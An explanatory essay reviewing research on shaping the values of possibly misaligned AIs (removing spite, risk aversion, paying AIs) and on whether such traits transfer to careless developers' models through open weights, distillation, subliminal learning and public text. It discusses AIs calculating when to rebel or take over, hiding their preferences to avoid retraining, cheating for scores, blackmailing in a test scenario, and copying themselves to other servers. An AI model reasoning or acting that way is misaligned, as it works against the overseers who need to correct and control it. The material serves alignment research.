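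Macé and colleagues are not confident that reducing spite in misaligned AIs is possible. They keep working on it because they have read nothing that strongly rules it out, and because some of the measures may require few resources and it may be easy to persuade developers to adopt them.

The measures require a developer that controls the scoring rule, the training games or the human examples, and is willing to change them. The developer doesn't have to monitor its AI after release, which makes this one of the less demanding proposals. It doesn't even have to care about spite if its supplier of training games has already removed the ones likely to encourage it.

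### Risk aversion and the price of cooperation

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a June paper from Forethought, proposes that developers make AIs risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It could have any final goal, including one its developer never intended.

If a misaligned AI openly pursues its own goals, its developer will probably retrain it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developer could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money on whatever it wants, subject to some checks. But this would be ruinously expensive if the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a 50% chance of a fortune as much as half that fortune for certain. If such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will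 cooperate only for more than half of all resources, even if it is certain that humans will pay. Nobody would want to hand over that much, and the AI would have good reason to doubt a promise to do so.

For a risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how risk-averse it is. Utility starts at zero and approaches 1 as wealth grows. With α = 0.01, the AI gets a utility of about 0.63 from $100 and 0.98 from $394, so any amount of additional wealth could add only another 0.02.

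Suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one makes it almost infinitely rich. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If the AI sees only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The smallest whole-dollar offer that raises this above 0.5 is $394.

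If p is the probability the AI assigns to getting the payment and q is its chance of a successful rebellion, the payment must be greater than (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). The table uses α = 0.01 and rounds up to the next dollar. The last column gives the share of all resources that a risk-neutral AI would need.

| Trust in payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Risk-averse AI | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
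| 51% | 50% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | $450 | 99% |
| 51% | 1% | $2 | 2% |
| 50% | 51% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

As the last row shows, no sum will persuade an AI to cooperate if it thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to be made. An extremely powerful AI might be nearly certain of success, so the proposal is meant for weaker ones. Thornley and MacAskill hope these weaker AIs would reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

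This limit may matter less for a careless developer's AI if the leading labs have succeeded, because that AI would face stronger aligned AIs and probably have little chance of winning. At a 1% chance of winning, the risk-averse AI would accept $2, while a risk-neutral one would still want about a fiftieth of everything.

### How much risk aversion?

At an interest rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If copies of an AI care only about their own pay, the developer has to pay each of them, which comes to about $100,000 a day for a million copies. That is still a tiny fraction of what their work would be worth. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge an AI and partly because AIs may deserve fair pay.

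The AI could also be much less risk-averse. With an α of 0.000001, it would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but a payment of about $3.94 million would still stop it from rebelling in the main example. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which a company might be willing to pay for superhuman work.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because it can make a small, low-risk theft more attractive than cooperation. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With risk aversion of α = 0.01, the AI cooperates. It switches to theft, by the paper's formula, once α rises above roughly 0.07, because it then values $10 about half as much as $394 and is almost twice as likely to get the $10.

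Current models are far less cautious than the AI in the main example. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15% of the average value of a gamble with $10 million stakes to avoid the risk. An AI with α = 0.01 would accept about $70 in place of a 50% chance of any fortune, however large.

The recommended function also keeps the AI from becoming bolder as it gets richer. Any money the AI already has multiplies the difference between any two options by the same factor, so its choices stay the same. Because the AI avoids risky investments too, a misaligned one would be slower to gain influence by growing its savings.

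An AI with this function that dislikes each gamble in a series of independent gambles also dislikes the whole series. It therefore has no reason to give up these odd preferences on the grounds that a gamble it keeps refusing would pay off well over a thousand repetitions. That argument does work against many other kinds of risk aversion.

### How developers would train it

A developer could write risk aversion into the document that describes how its AI should behave, or train the AI on hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest using real money. The developer would offer the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the desired utility function, and let the AI spend its winnings.

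A more ambitious method is to pay the AI each time it earns a reward in ordinary training, with payments set so that equal rewards add equal utility. Suppose each reward adds 0.1 to the utility of an AI with α = 0.01 and no savings. The AI gets $10.54 for the first reward, $11.78 for the second and $13.35 for the third, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Training that raises the AI's average reward then also raises its average utility from money, so the developer can train skill and risk aversion together. Each reward has to add only a little utility, since at 0.1 per reward the tenth would require an infinite payment.

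Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to train than obedience, for reasons similar to Finnveden's. Many final goals and many degrees of risk aversion would be good enough, and a developer can easily check whether an AI chose the right gamble. It is uncertain whether risk aversion would persist when an AI could gain control of the whole world.

Training could also have side effects like those in the experiments on emergent misalignment. An AI that learns to avoid gambles might take on the character of a timid or regretful person, and with it other traits the developer doesn't want.

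### Fear of catastrophe and missing warnings

The utility function levels off for large gains but falls steeply for losses. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones gives up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared this much about avoiding disaster might refuse any instruction that carried a tiny risk. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a small chance of something worse.

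Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment usually solves this, because the AI can use the money to make a catastrophe less severe, and a risk-averse AI values that almost as much as preventing one. If it's more than 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make one about ten times as likely. Payment doesn't work in every case, so they advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

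Fear of losses may also make an AI give in to threats. That would be useful if only the misaligned AI had the trait, because others could deter it more easily. But if the leading labs gave the trait to their aligned AIs and a careless developer's AI lacked it, the careless developer's AI might have the advantage in a confrontation.

Another worry, from a reader of Forethought's newsletter, was that if risk-averse AIs rebel only when they are almost sure to win, people will never see the failed attempts that could have warned them. The reply was that an AI could be paid to give the same warning by showing convincing evidence of its misalignment. For instance, a developer could give the AI money with no conditions and see whether it spent it on paperclips. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the proposal added that waiting for a failed rebellion means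 accepting a real chance of a successful one, because only an attempt that got quite far would be likely to convince governments. On one set of illustrative numbers, that chance was more than 1%.

This is a good reply for a developer that pays its AIs and looks at what they buy. A careless developer would probably do neither, but it might also miss a failed rebellion, especially if the AI had only tried to copy itself to another server.

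### Who would pay?

Risk aversion demands more of a developer than removing spite does, because someone has to train the trait and someone has to pay the AI to cooperate. If nobody pays, a misaligned AI with no money gains nothing by cooperating, so even a rebellion with a 1% chance of success looks better to it, and the training has achieved very little.

Someone other than the developer could pay the AIs. Thornley and MacAskill suggest, among other arrangements, a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs. Such a trust might make offers to AIs whose developers had never thought of paying them. Those AIs would need to have the trait already, perhaps from the open-weight model they were built on, and they would need to know about the trust and believe it would pay.

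Convincing an AI that an offer is real may be the hardest part of making a deal with it. A developer controls nearly everything its AI sees, so the AI has reason to doubt any promise. The paper also warns that developers and users will make fake offers to AIs, which will make real ones less credible. If there are many developers, a few dishonest ones could make it harder for the rest to reach deals with their AIs.

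### Satisfying cheap preferences

Some unintended preferences might take so few resources to satisfy that a developer could simply satisfy them. The most plausible example is an AI that has learned a preference for high scores, since scores play a large part in its training. Its developer could give it nearly full marks after every job, as long as nobody catches it undermining the developer's control. Unlike the risk-aversion proposal, which requires the developer to instil a new trait, this only requires finding out what the AI already prefers.

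To measure how much an AI values a guaranteed score, the developer could offer it a choice between that score and a gamble on the best possible one. Suppose the AI prefers the guaranteed score to a gamble with a 95% chance of the best result and a 5% chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, the guaranteed score is then worth at least 0.95 to the AI. If the AI is 90% sure that the developer will keep its word, cooperation is worth at least about 0.86, so the AI has a reason to rebel only if its chance of success is higher than about 86%. The developer can repeat the test for different kinds of work, because an AI that writes code may want something different from one that chats with customers.

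The method might also make an AI more useful. If an AI mostly wants to help but sometimes cheats for a better score, guaranteeing the score removes its reason to cheat. This would be especially valuable in safety research, where people often can't tell good work from bad. But an AI with a guaranteed score may also put in less effort.

An AI with several motives is a bigger danger. Suppose it mostly wants high scores but also has a weaker, hidden wish for power. Once the developer guarantees the scores, the wish for power may become its main remaining motive. The AI would still fear losing its scores if the developer caught it misbehaving, but it would no longer have its most harmless motive for doing the work. So before guaranteeing the scores, the developer needs good evidence that the AI's other motives are harmless.

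That evidence is hard to get, because an AI may hide what it wants if it expects disapproval or retraining, or if it thinks the offer is just another test. The proposal assumes a developer that suspects its AI has unintended preferences, tests for them patiently, keeps its promises and watches for misbehaviour. The method costs very little money, but few careless developers would meet the other conditions. It is hedging work only in a loose sense, because it changes how the developer treats the AI without changing the AI's values. To influence a careless developer's AI, someone would have to make its unintended preferences easy to satisfy beforehand, and someone else would still have to satisfy them.

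### Values that are easy to accommodate

The useful traits Finnveden lists for Forethought also include "porous values", which other actors can satisfy without giving up much themselves. For example, almost anyone could accommodate an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi on a single machine, whereas an AI that wants to turn every star into computers is in conflict with anyone who wants to use a star for something else.

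It is hard to define how easy an AI is to satisfy. The measure could be how many possible futures would satisfy the AI, how satisfied it will be if nobody does anything for it, or how much it demands in negotiations, and an AI can be easy to satisfy by one measure but not another. For example, an AI that only wants not to be deleted would be content in a huge range of futures, but if its developer routinely deletes old models, it will be very dissatisfied unless someone steps in.

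How far an AI's preferences extend also matters. If it cares only about its immediate surroundings, distant actors can hardly offend it, but they also have little to offer it in a trade, so it may be harder to bargain with. If it cares about the whole universe, anyone anywhere can do something it wants or threaten to do something it hates.

Risk aversion can make an AI's values easier to accommodate, because a modest share of resources is then almost as good for it as a large one. An AI that already has most of what it wants may also be more inclined to avoid a fight than one with nothing to lose.

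These ideas are at an earlier stage than the work on spite or risk aversion. Before any developer could apply them, researchers would have to decide which kind of easily satisfied preference is best and find a way to train it. A conscientious developer might then add this to its usual training, particularly if doing so had no downside. But if that developer keeps control of its AI, the AI acts on its owners' preferences, and its own would make little difference. Easily satisfied preferences would help most in the AIs of developers that lose control, and some of those developers will not have heard of the idea.

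## Evidence on whether such values would reach a careless developer's AI

A company that never tests its AI for deception is unlikely to train it not to be spiteful or to set aside money to pay it. If a leading lab learns how to make an AI's unintended goals less harmful, the benefit may be limited to that lab's own models, which need it least if the lab has succeeded at alignment.

The trait could reach a careless developer's AI in four ways. The developer might build on an open-weight model that already has the trait, train on the outputs of a model that has it, pretrain on public text that encourages it, or adopt a published method because it costs almost nothing. In each case, the developer has to use the source, someone has to have put the trait there, and the trait has to survive whatever makes the AI misaligned. If the chances of these three conditions were 80%, 25% and 25%, the trait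 would have a 5% chance of reaching the AI, which is the figure used in the invented example at the start.

The trait has to survive in the copies that become misaligned, and a high overall survival rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a thousand companies each fine-tune a model that lacks spite, and 950 of the copies still lack it. If 20 copies become misaligned and all 20 are among the 50 that lost the trait, the trait reaches none of the misaligned copies, even though it survived in 95% of all copies.

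### Building on an open model

A model's existing habits often survive fine-tuning if the new data doesn't cover them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how long good habits last. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, they added invented news articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a tempting choice and does the right thing. These made up about 1% of its training data.

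They then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. On questions that matched the invented documents, the ordinary model picked the misaligned answer 45% of the time, while the model with the extra text picked it 9% of the time.

All the models then went through the same later training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Nothing in this training aimed to preserve the difference between them. When afterwards instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra text. The advantage also remained after further training on harmless data. So a habit from the original developer can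 persist through a good deal of later training by people who pay no attention to it.

But the extra text gave no protection against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on flawed data. This is a serious failure because flawed data is one of the more likely ways for a careless developer to end up with a misaligned AI. The good habits would survive if a firm used decent data, but its AI would then have little need of them. Tice and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning, in which an AI can learn to cheat for rewards.

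The failure doesn't rule out hedging traits. The extra text taught alignment in general, which a misaligned model has lost by definition, but such a model might still lack spite. However, according to the leading explanation, bad data works by making a model act like a different character. If so, the old character's traits may disappear with it.

Someone also has to put the trait into open models before their release. The strongest open models have come from companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so researchers at a leading lab would have to persuade these competitors to add a trait with no obvious commercial benefit.

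### Training on another model's outputs

A developer that can't download a leading lab's model can still pay to use it, collect its answers and train another AI on them. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a programming agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, that learned from records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work and picked up Claude's full repertoire of actions. Such records plainly show working habits, but a record of someone repairing software seems to contain nothing about spite.

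A trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy often came to prefer owls too.

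The researchers also proved a theorem, restated in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces will, on average, move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A careless developer's AI would usually not share its starting weights with a leading lab's model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much this matters, using small models with known training histories. They gave each teacher model a favourite animal, trained student models on numbers it generated, and trained control students on numbers from a model with no such preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in that likelihood among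 those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

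Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible, but usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. Some traits transfer more readily than others. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to identify as GPT, removed all such names from its outputs, and trained a Gemma model on 100,000 of the resulting outputs. The Gemma model then ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

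The training technique also affects how much data is needed to pass on a preference. Many developers save money by using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect also occurs without LoRA, contrary to the conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. With about 26,000 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all changed. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly to both kinds of student. Because LoRA needs much less data, such values would be more likely to reach a careless developer's AI if small companies favour LoRA.

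#### From number lists to ordinary answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested a more realistic case. It used useful answers, which developers normally train on, instead of lists of numbers, and it studied a disposition towards other people instead of a favourite animal. Tang and Yen made two versions of a large Qwen model, one more willing than the other to risk harm to people for a business objective. Both versions answered science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

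They then trained smaller models from three families on these answers and put them in the position of a manager who must choose between an objective and someone's safety. A small Qwen model avoided the harm 59% of the time when its teacher was the careful version and 31% when it was the callous one. For IBM's Granite, from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%.

This is the best evidence that hedging traits could pass from one model to another through outputs, because Granite and Qwen were built by companies that share no model and the answers looked ordinary. The difference remained after later training that rewarded safer answers. But transfer was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and students of the careful Qwen teacher did not become consistently better at refusing harmful requests. They also became more reluctant to pursue the objective when only property was at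 risk, so a developer might find them less useful.

In an article for Forethought, Finnveden proposes experiments that give models dilemmas in which being nice, being cooperative and having integrity call for different actions, to learn which traits go together. If a lack of spite usually comes with some trait that passes easily between models, researchers could try to spread that trait.

Arthur Conmy, in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), studied traits that released models already had. Google's Gemma 4 resorts to blackmail nearly every time in one version of an Anthropic test scenario in which the AI's goals conflict with its company's. Training Nvidia's Nemotron on Gemma's answers to general questions raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but the same procedure left a Qwen model at 0–1%. Nobody could have predicted from the training data alone which of the two models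 would become more likely to blackmail.

Training on other data can easily undo a trait that one model has picked up from another. Conmy trained a Llama model on a Qwen model's answers, after removing everything about sensitive Chinese topics. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen, compared with 1% before training. When the training data also included another model's honest answers to 660 questions about China, the rate fell to about 5%. A careless developer that mixed data from several models might remove a good trait in the same way, without knowing it had been there.

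#### Rare traits and long chains

Traits that a model seldom displays are harder to pass on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examined a teacher model with a hidden trigger that made it refuse requests. Student models trained only on the teacher's text picked up this behavior weakly or not at all. Transfer could be substantial when students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words, but customers of a closed model often see little more than its text.

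Vengefulness resembles a hidden trigger in this respect, since it shows only after a provocation. A million polite answers about cooking may reveal little about whether their author would take revenge. Tang and Yen's result gives some hope, because a willingness to accept harm left traces in answers about science. But their two teachers differed in what they would do in fairly common workplace dilemmas, so the result may not extend to a trait that shows so rarely.

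A trait may also pass through several models before it reaches the careless developer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains in which each model learned from the one before. The trait, as measured from the models' internal activity, dropped sharply at the first step and then declined slowly. After ten generations it was at about 58% of the original teacher's value, and if the trend continued, it would still be at 45% after a hundred. However, a model can carry a trait internally without acting on it in a new context.

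A trait that a student model picks up from a teacher model can depend heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under an instruction that said the student was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals. The rate was 13% without any instruction, not far above the 9% for a model without this training, and about 1% under an instruction that called the student Qwen. Companies write their own instructions for the models they deploy, so a good trait that depended on the original wording could disappear as soon as the model was deployed.

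### Public text that many developers use

Developers who pretrain their own models collect much of their text from the same public web. Researchers who want to hedge against a misaligned AI could publish stories and articles in which AIs lose disputes without seeking revenge, and wait for these developers to collect them. Unlike the other routes, this one requires neither a cooperative lab nor a developer that borrows from other people's models.

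The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that public writing already affects models. When they removed most text about AI from the training data, misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31%. Adding invented documents with good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Even on questions the documents didn't cover, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 6%. Adding stories about misbehaving AIs made no difference on those questions, so researchers who publish warnings about spiteful AI are probably not doing much harm.

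Dilution is the main problem. The good examples made up about 5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the pretraining set, or 1%. In a hypothetical training run of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up only 0.05%, and keeping their share at 1% would take 100 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues don't know whether a fixed quantity is enough or whether it has to grow with the model's training data. A developer might also discard the documents because they look machine-written.

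Developers can use good examples much more efficiently than outsiders can, because they decide what a model trains on last. A model given only 500 million tokens of good examples, all at the end of pretraining, gave misaligned answers 15% of the time after later training, against 13% for a model given ten times as many throughout pretraining. Public text can therefore help most when a developer is willing to select it, which is not true of the developers that hedging work needs to reach.

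### Methods cheap enough to adopt

A careless developer may still adopt a method that adds almost no work or expense, particularly if it comes with data or software the developer was going to use anyway. Some dispositions seem easy to change. Tang and Yen made their careful and callous teachers using only 22 short scenarios, each with a careful and a callous ending. The large Qwen model originally avoided harm in 51% of tests. Training towards the careful endings raised this to 56%, and training towards the callous ones lowered it to 25%. Neither version became measurably worse at reasoning or following instructions.

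The method moved Qwen much further in the bad direction than in the good one, though a Mistral model improved more than Qwen did, from 37% to 48%. The method also takes some expertise, because it interferes with a model's internal activity during training. A small firm would probably use it only if someone had packaged it in an easy-to-use form.

Adding good examples to pretraining requires no new algorithm, but it lowered average scores on seven standard tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the models that received the examples late scored 47%, compared with 53% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal and expect small changes to reduce it further. A company that advertises its test scores may be less willing to accept a six-point drop for a benefit its customers can't see.

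The case for training risk attitudes still rests mostly on argument. Thornley and MacAskill, in a Forethought paper, note that people are usually cautious about money and somewhat misaligned with their employers, yet still do useful work for pay. They infer that a risk-averse AI could be useful too. They recommend that the leading companies start by measuring how risk-averse their AIs are and testing ways to change this. Even if an inexpensive method emerged, a careless developer would have little reason to use it unless it also planned to pay its AI.

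These experiments measure a method's drawbacks, not whether anyone would adopt it. Shared datasets are probably the best hope of reaching a careless developer's AI. Tice and colleagues took their later training data from a public collection made for the OLMo 3 model, and Conmy drew his questions from a related one, because ready-made data saves work. A small company might do the same and get any good examples in the collection. The OLMo 3 safety examples now mostly concern misuse and toxic language, and Tice and colleagues call for open datasets on severe misalignment. Someone could create these without having to persuade careless developers of anything. However, developers would use such data in fine-tuning, which Finnveden suspects often produces shallow changes.

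### Whether early traits shape final goals

All these experiments measure how a model behaves soon after training. Hedging work is meant to affect the goals that a far more capable AI ends up with, which may differ from what this early behavior suggests. Inheriting a good trait is most valuable if training is what Macé and colleagues call path-dependent, meaning that early motives become fixed as the final goal.

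In that case, an open model or a set of public documents influences an AI before the careless developer begins work, so the AI might already lack spite when the goal forms. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest, but haven't tested, that a model that starts its later training with good habits may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then protect it by pretending to be aligned.

Researchers would still have to predict what an early trait will become, which could be hard because later training can reverse its effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on many stories about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining behaved slightly worse than the ordinary model at first, but better after both received the same later training. Learning to recognise bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to correct. When the stories came only near the end of pretraining, the harm could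 persist.

If training isn't path-dependent, an AI's earlier character makes little difference to its final goal, so inheriting a good character from an open model would be nearly worthless after enough further training. Researchers could still try to influence the scoring rule and the training tasks. But the careless developer chooses both, so only a cheap method or a shared set of training tasks would be likely to reach its AI.

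People have similar brains and nearly identical genes, yet some are kind and others are vindictive, so fairly small differences in genes and experience can evidently produce very different motives. This is a loose reason to think that an AI's goals are not fixed in advance and that training choices plausibly affect them, though it doesn't show that anyone can make those choices well.

Macé and colleagues say they would give up if neural networks turned out not to form motives about whether others get what they want, even after long training in situations with mixed interests. They would also give up if such motives formed but never carried over into the final goal. Researchers could also design training tasks to produce a particular motive and check whether it appears in new situations as predicted. Macé and colleagues expect alignment researchers to settle these questions, since their own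 group is not well placed to do so.

Today's models provide only indirect evidence about far more capable ones. Most of the students in these experiments were small, and the experiments measured preferences for animals or choices in short written scenarios. A far more capable AI might understand its own training, notice that someone had tried to shape its values, and decide for itself whether to keep them. It would also probably go through much more reinforcement learning than any of these students, which would give an inherited trait more chances to disappear.

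Researchers could test this more directly with current models. They could train an open model to lack spite and give it to other teams, who would make it misaligned by rewarding it for results it could fake. Comparing its vengefulness with that of a misaligned copy of the original model would show how much of the trait survives misalignment.

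## Whether the work is worth it for someone optimistic about alignment

The expected benefit of hedging work is the product of four factors: the chance that a misaligned AI exists, the chance that it gains influence, reach, and the share of the loss that better values would prevent. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, but omitting it doesn't affect comparisons between cases where it is the same.

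Suppose an optimist puts the chance that a leading lab deploys a misaligned AI at 5%. That AI would be among the most capable in the world, so she gives it a 50% chance of gaining influence. Hedging researchers can work at the leading labs or talk to people who do, so she puts reach at 30%. The product is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.0075. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Other developers matter in the remaining 95% of cases. She thinks there is a 70% chance that one of them deploys a misaligned AI, but only a 5% chance that it gains influence among stronger, aligned AIs and a 5% chance that hedging work has shaped it. This adds 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0017. Careless developers strengthen her case for hedging by a little over a fifth, although she thinks a misaligned AI is 13 times as likely to come from them as from a leading lab.

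The table shows what happens when one of her estimates for the other developers changes.

| Case | Misaligned AI exists | Gains influence | Reach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab fails | 5% | 50% | 30% | 0.0075 |
| Leading labs succeed, another developer fails | 95% × 70% | 5% | 5% | 0.0017 |
| The same, but failure elsewhere is certain | 95% × 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.0024 |
| The same as the second row, but with more influence | 95% × 70% | 20% | 5% | 0.0067 |
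| The same as the second row, but with more reach | 95% × 70% | 5% | 30% | 0.0100 |

Even proof that some careless developer will deploy a misaligned AI would add only 0.0007, because the estimate is already 70%. Influence and reach are each estimated at 5% and could be several times higher. If reach were 30% for other developers too, those developers would add about 0.01, more than doubling the original case. If it were 0.5%, they would add less than 0.0002. Studying whether a good trait survives careless retraining would therefore help more in deciding whether hedging is worthwhile than studying whether careless developers will fail.

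The total also depends on how optimistic she is. Someone who put the chance of failure at the leading labs at 50% would get a total of about 0.076, eight times the optimist's 0.0092. At about 1.2%, the leading labs and the other developers would contribute equally, but the total would be only 0.0035. Optimism therefore weakens the case for hedging, but the total doesn't fall to zero however confident one is in the leading labs, because careless developers still add to it.

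### Conflict with an aligned AI

The calculation assumes the loss is equally large whoever deploys the misaligned AI. Macé and colleagues give a reason to think it could be larger in a world that also contains aligned AIs. A war between an aligned AI and a misaligned one destroys resources that the aligned AI would have used on people's behalf, whereas people have little left to lose from a war between two AIs if every powerful AI already ignores what they want.

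Suppose that two AIs share 100 units of resources and that a war between them would destroy 40. If neither cares about people, people get nothing whether or not there is a war. If one is aligned, it might keep 90 units for people under a peace agreement. In a war, it might have a 90% chance of winning the remaining 60 units, which would leave people with 54 on average, 36 fewer than under peace. Spite makes such a war more likely.

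Finnveden's article for Forethought supports this argument indirectly. He thinks people have less reason to care about how a misaligned AI treats other misaligned AIs than about how it treats humans. A misaligned AI has to deal with people and the AIs that serve them if the leading labs succeed, but may have only other misaligned AIs to deal with if the labs fail.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences such as spite rather than bargaining habits because an AI will generally try to preserve its preferences even as it changes other things about itself. They add that spite could keep aligned AIs from forming alliances to deter a misaligned one. To prevent that, the leading labs would only have to remove spite from their own models, so it would matter little whether other developers adopted the work.

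Careless developers would contribute as much to the optimist's case as the leading labs do only if the loss at stake were about four and a half times as large when careless developers fail as when leading labs do. The argument from conflict could conceivably justify a factor of that size. But one leading lab might fail while the others succeed, and its misaligned AI would also face aligned ones. The argument therefore also raises the value of hedging at the leading labs, so it increases the relative importance of careless developers less than it first appears to.

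### Whether aligned AIs would simply prevail

If the aligned AIs were overwhelmingly stronger, there might be no war to worry about. A misaligned AI that expected to lose would take whatever terms it could get, and if it attacked anyway, the fight would be short. It might never even be in a position to bargain or fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misalignment alone doesn't endanger civilisation, because limited permissions, restricted autonomy and effective supervision may contain its consequences.

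However, a large advantage in strength doesn't guarantee peace. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that human wars are costly, so there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer. Intelligent, rational opponents ought to find it, but he gives three main reasons why they might not.

One is hidden information. Suppose an aligned AI controls all 100 units of resources and must decide how much to offer a misaligned one. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the misaligned AI is weak and will accept 1 unit, and a 10% chance that it has a secret weapon and will fight if offered less than 20. A fight would leave the aligned AI with only 50 units. Offering 1 unit leaves it with 94.1 on average, while offering 20 leaves it with 80 for certain, so the low offer is better despite the 10% risk of war. If the aligned AI had known about the weapon, it would have offered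 20 units, and both sides would have been better off.

The misaligned AI could reveal its weapon to get the better offer, but if the weapon is an unknown security hole in the power grid, the other side could then patch it. Clifton suggests that AIs might solve this by exchanging copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and report back only what the two sides needed to reach a deal.

The second reason is that promises may not be credible. Clifton gives the example of a country that expects its neighbour to become much more powerful and attacks while it still can. The neighbour would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. A careless developer's AI could be in the first country's position if the aligned AIs around it were improving every month. If the optimist is right that aligned AIs will pull ahead, that prospect might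 prompt the careless developer's AI to attack early.

The third reason is that the two sides may make incompatible commitments. Each might commit to a minimum demand, hoping the other will back down, when the two demands add up to more than there is to share. Better ways of making commitments don't solve this, because each side has to commit before it knows what the other has done. Clifton warns that they could make things worse by emboldening AIs to threaten more often.

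Highly capable AIs may eventually settle their disputes better than people do. For example, two of them could enforce a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But Clifton expects such solutions to be least available early on. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals, and AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can prove their intentions are peaceful. Spite and a taste for risk make all three problems worse, though Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it sees no downside to war.

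The view that aligned AIs would prevail also assumes they are on the same side. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs which follow different people's intentions will take on those people's conflicts and act on them faster than any existing human process can resolve them. Two rival governments could each have a perfectly obedient AI and use it mainly against the other. A misaligned AI might then survive because neither government would let the other's AI search its networks.

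The argument from conflict is therefore sound, but it applies only to a misaligned AI that is strong enough to do serious damage and too weak to take over outright. A small company's customer-service agent is unlikely to be in that range. The optimist's 5% chance of influence already reflects this, so the argument increases how much is at stake if the AI gains influence, but not the chance that it will.

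### How bad a future run by misaligned AI would be

The share of the loss that hedging could avert also depends on how good or bad a future run by a misaligned AI would be, and people disagree about this. On a scale where an empty universe scores 0 and the best possible future scores 100, some people put this future at about 0, because they expect the AI to fill the universe with things that have no value. Others give it a positive score, since the AI might have worthwhile experiences or trade with distant civilisations that want something good. Still others think it could score well below 0, because the AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

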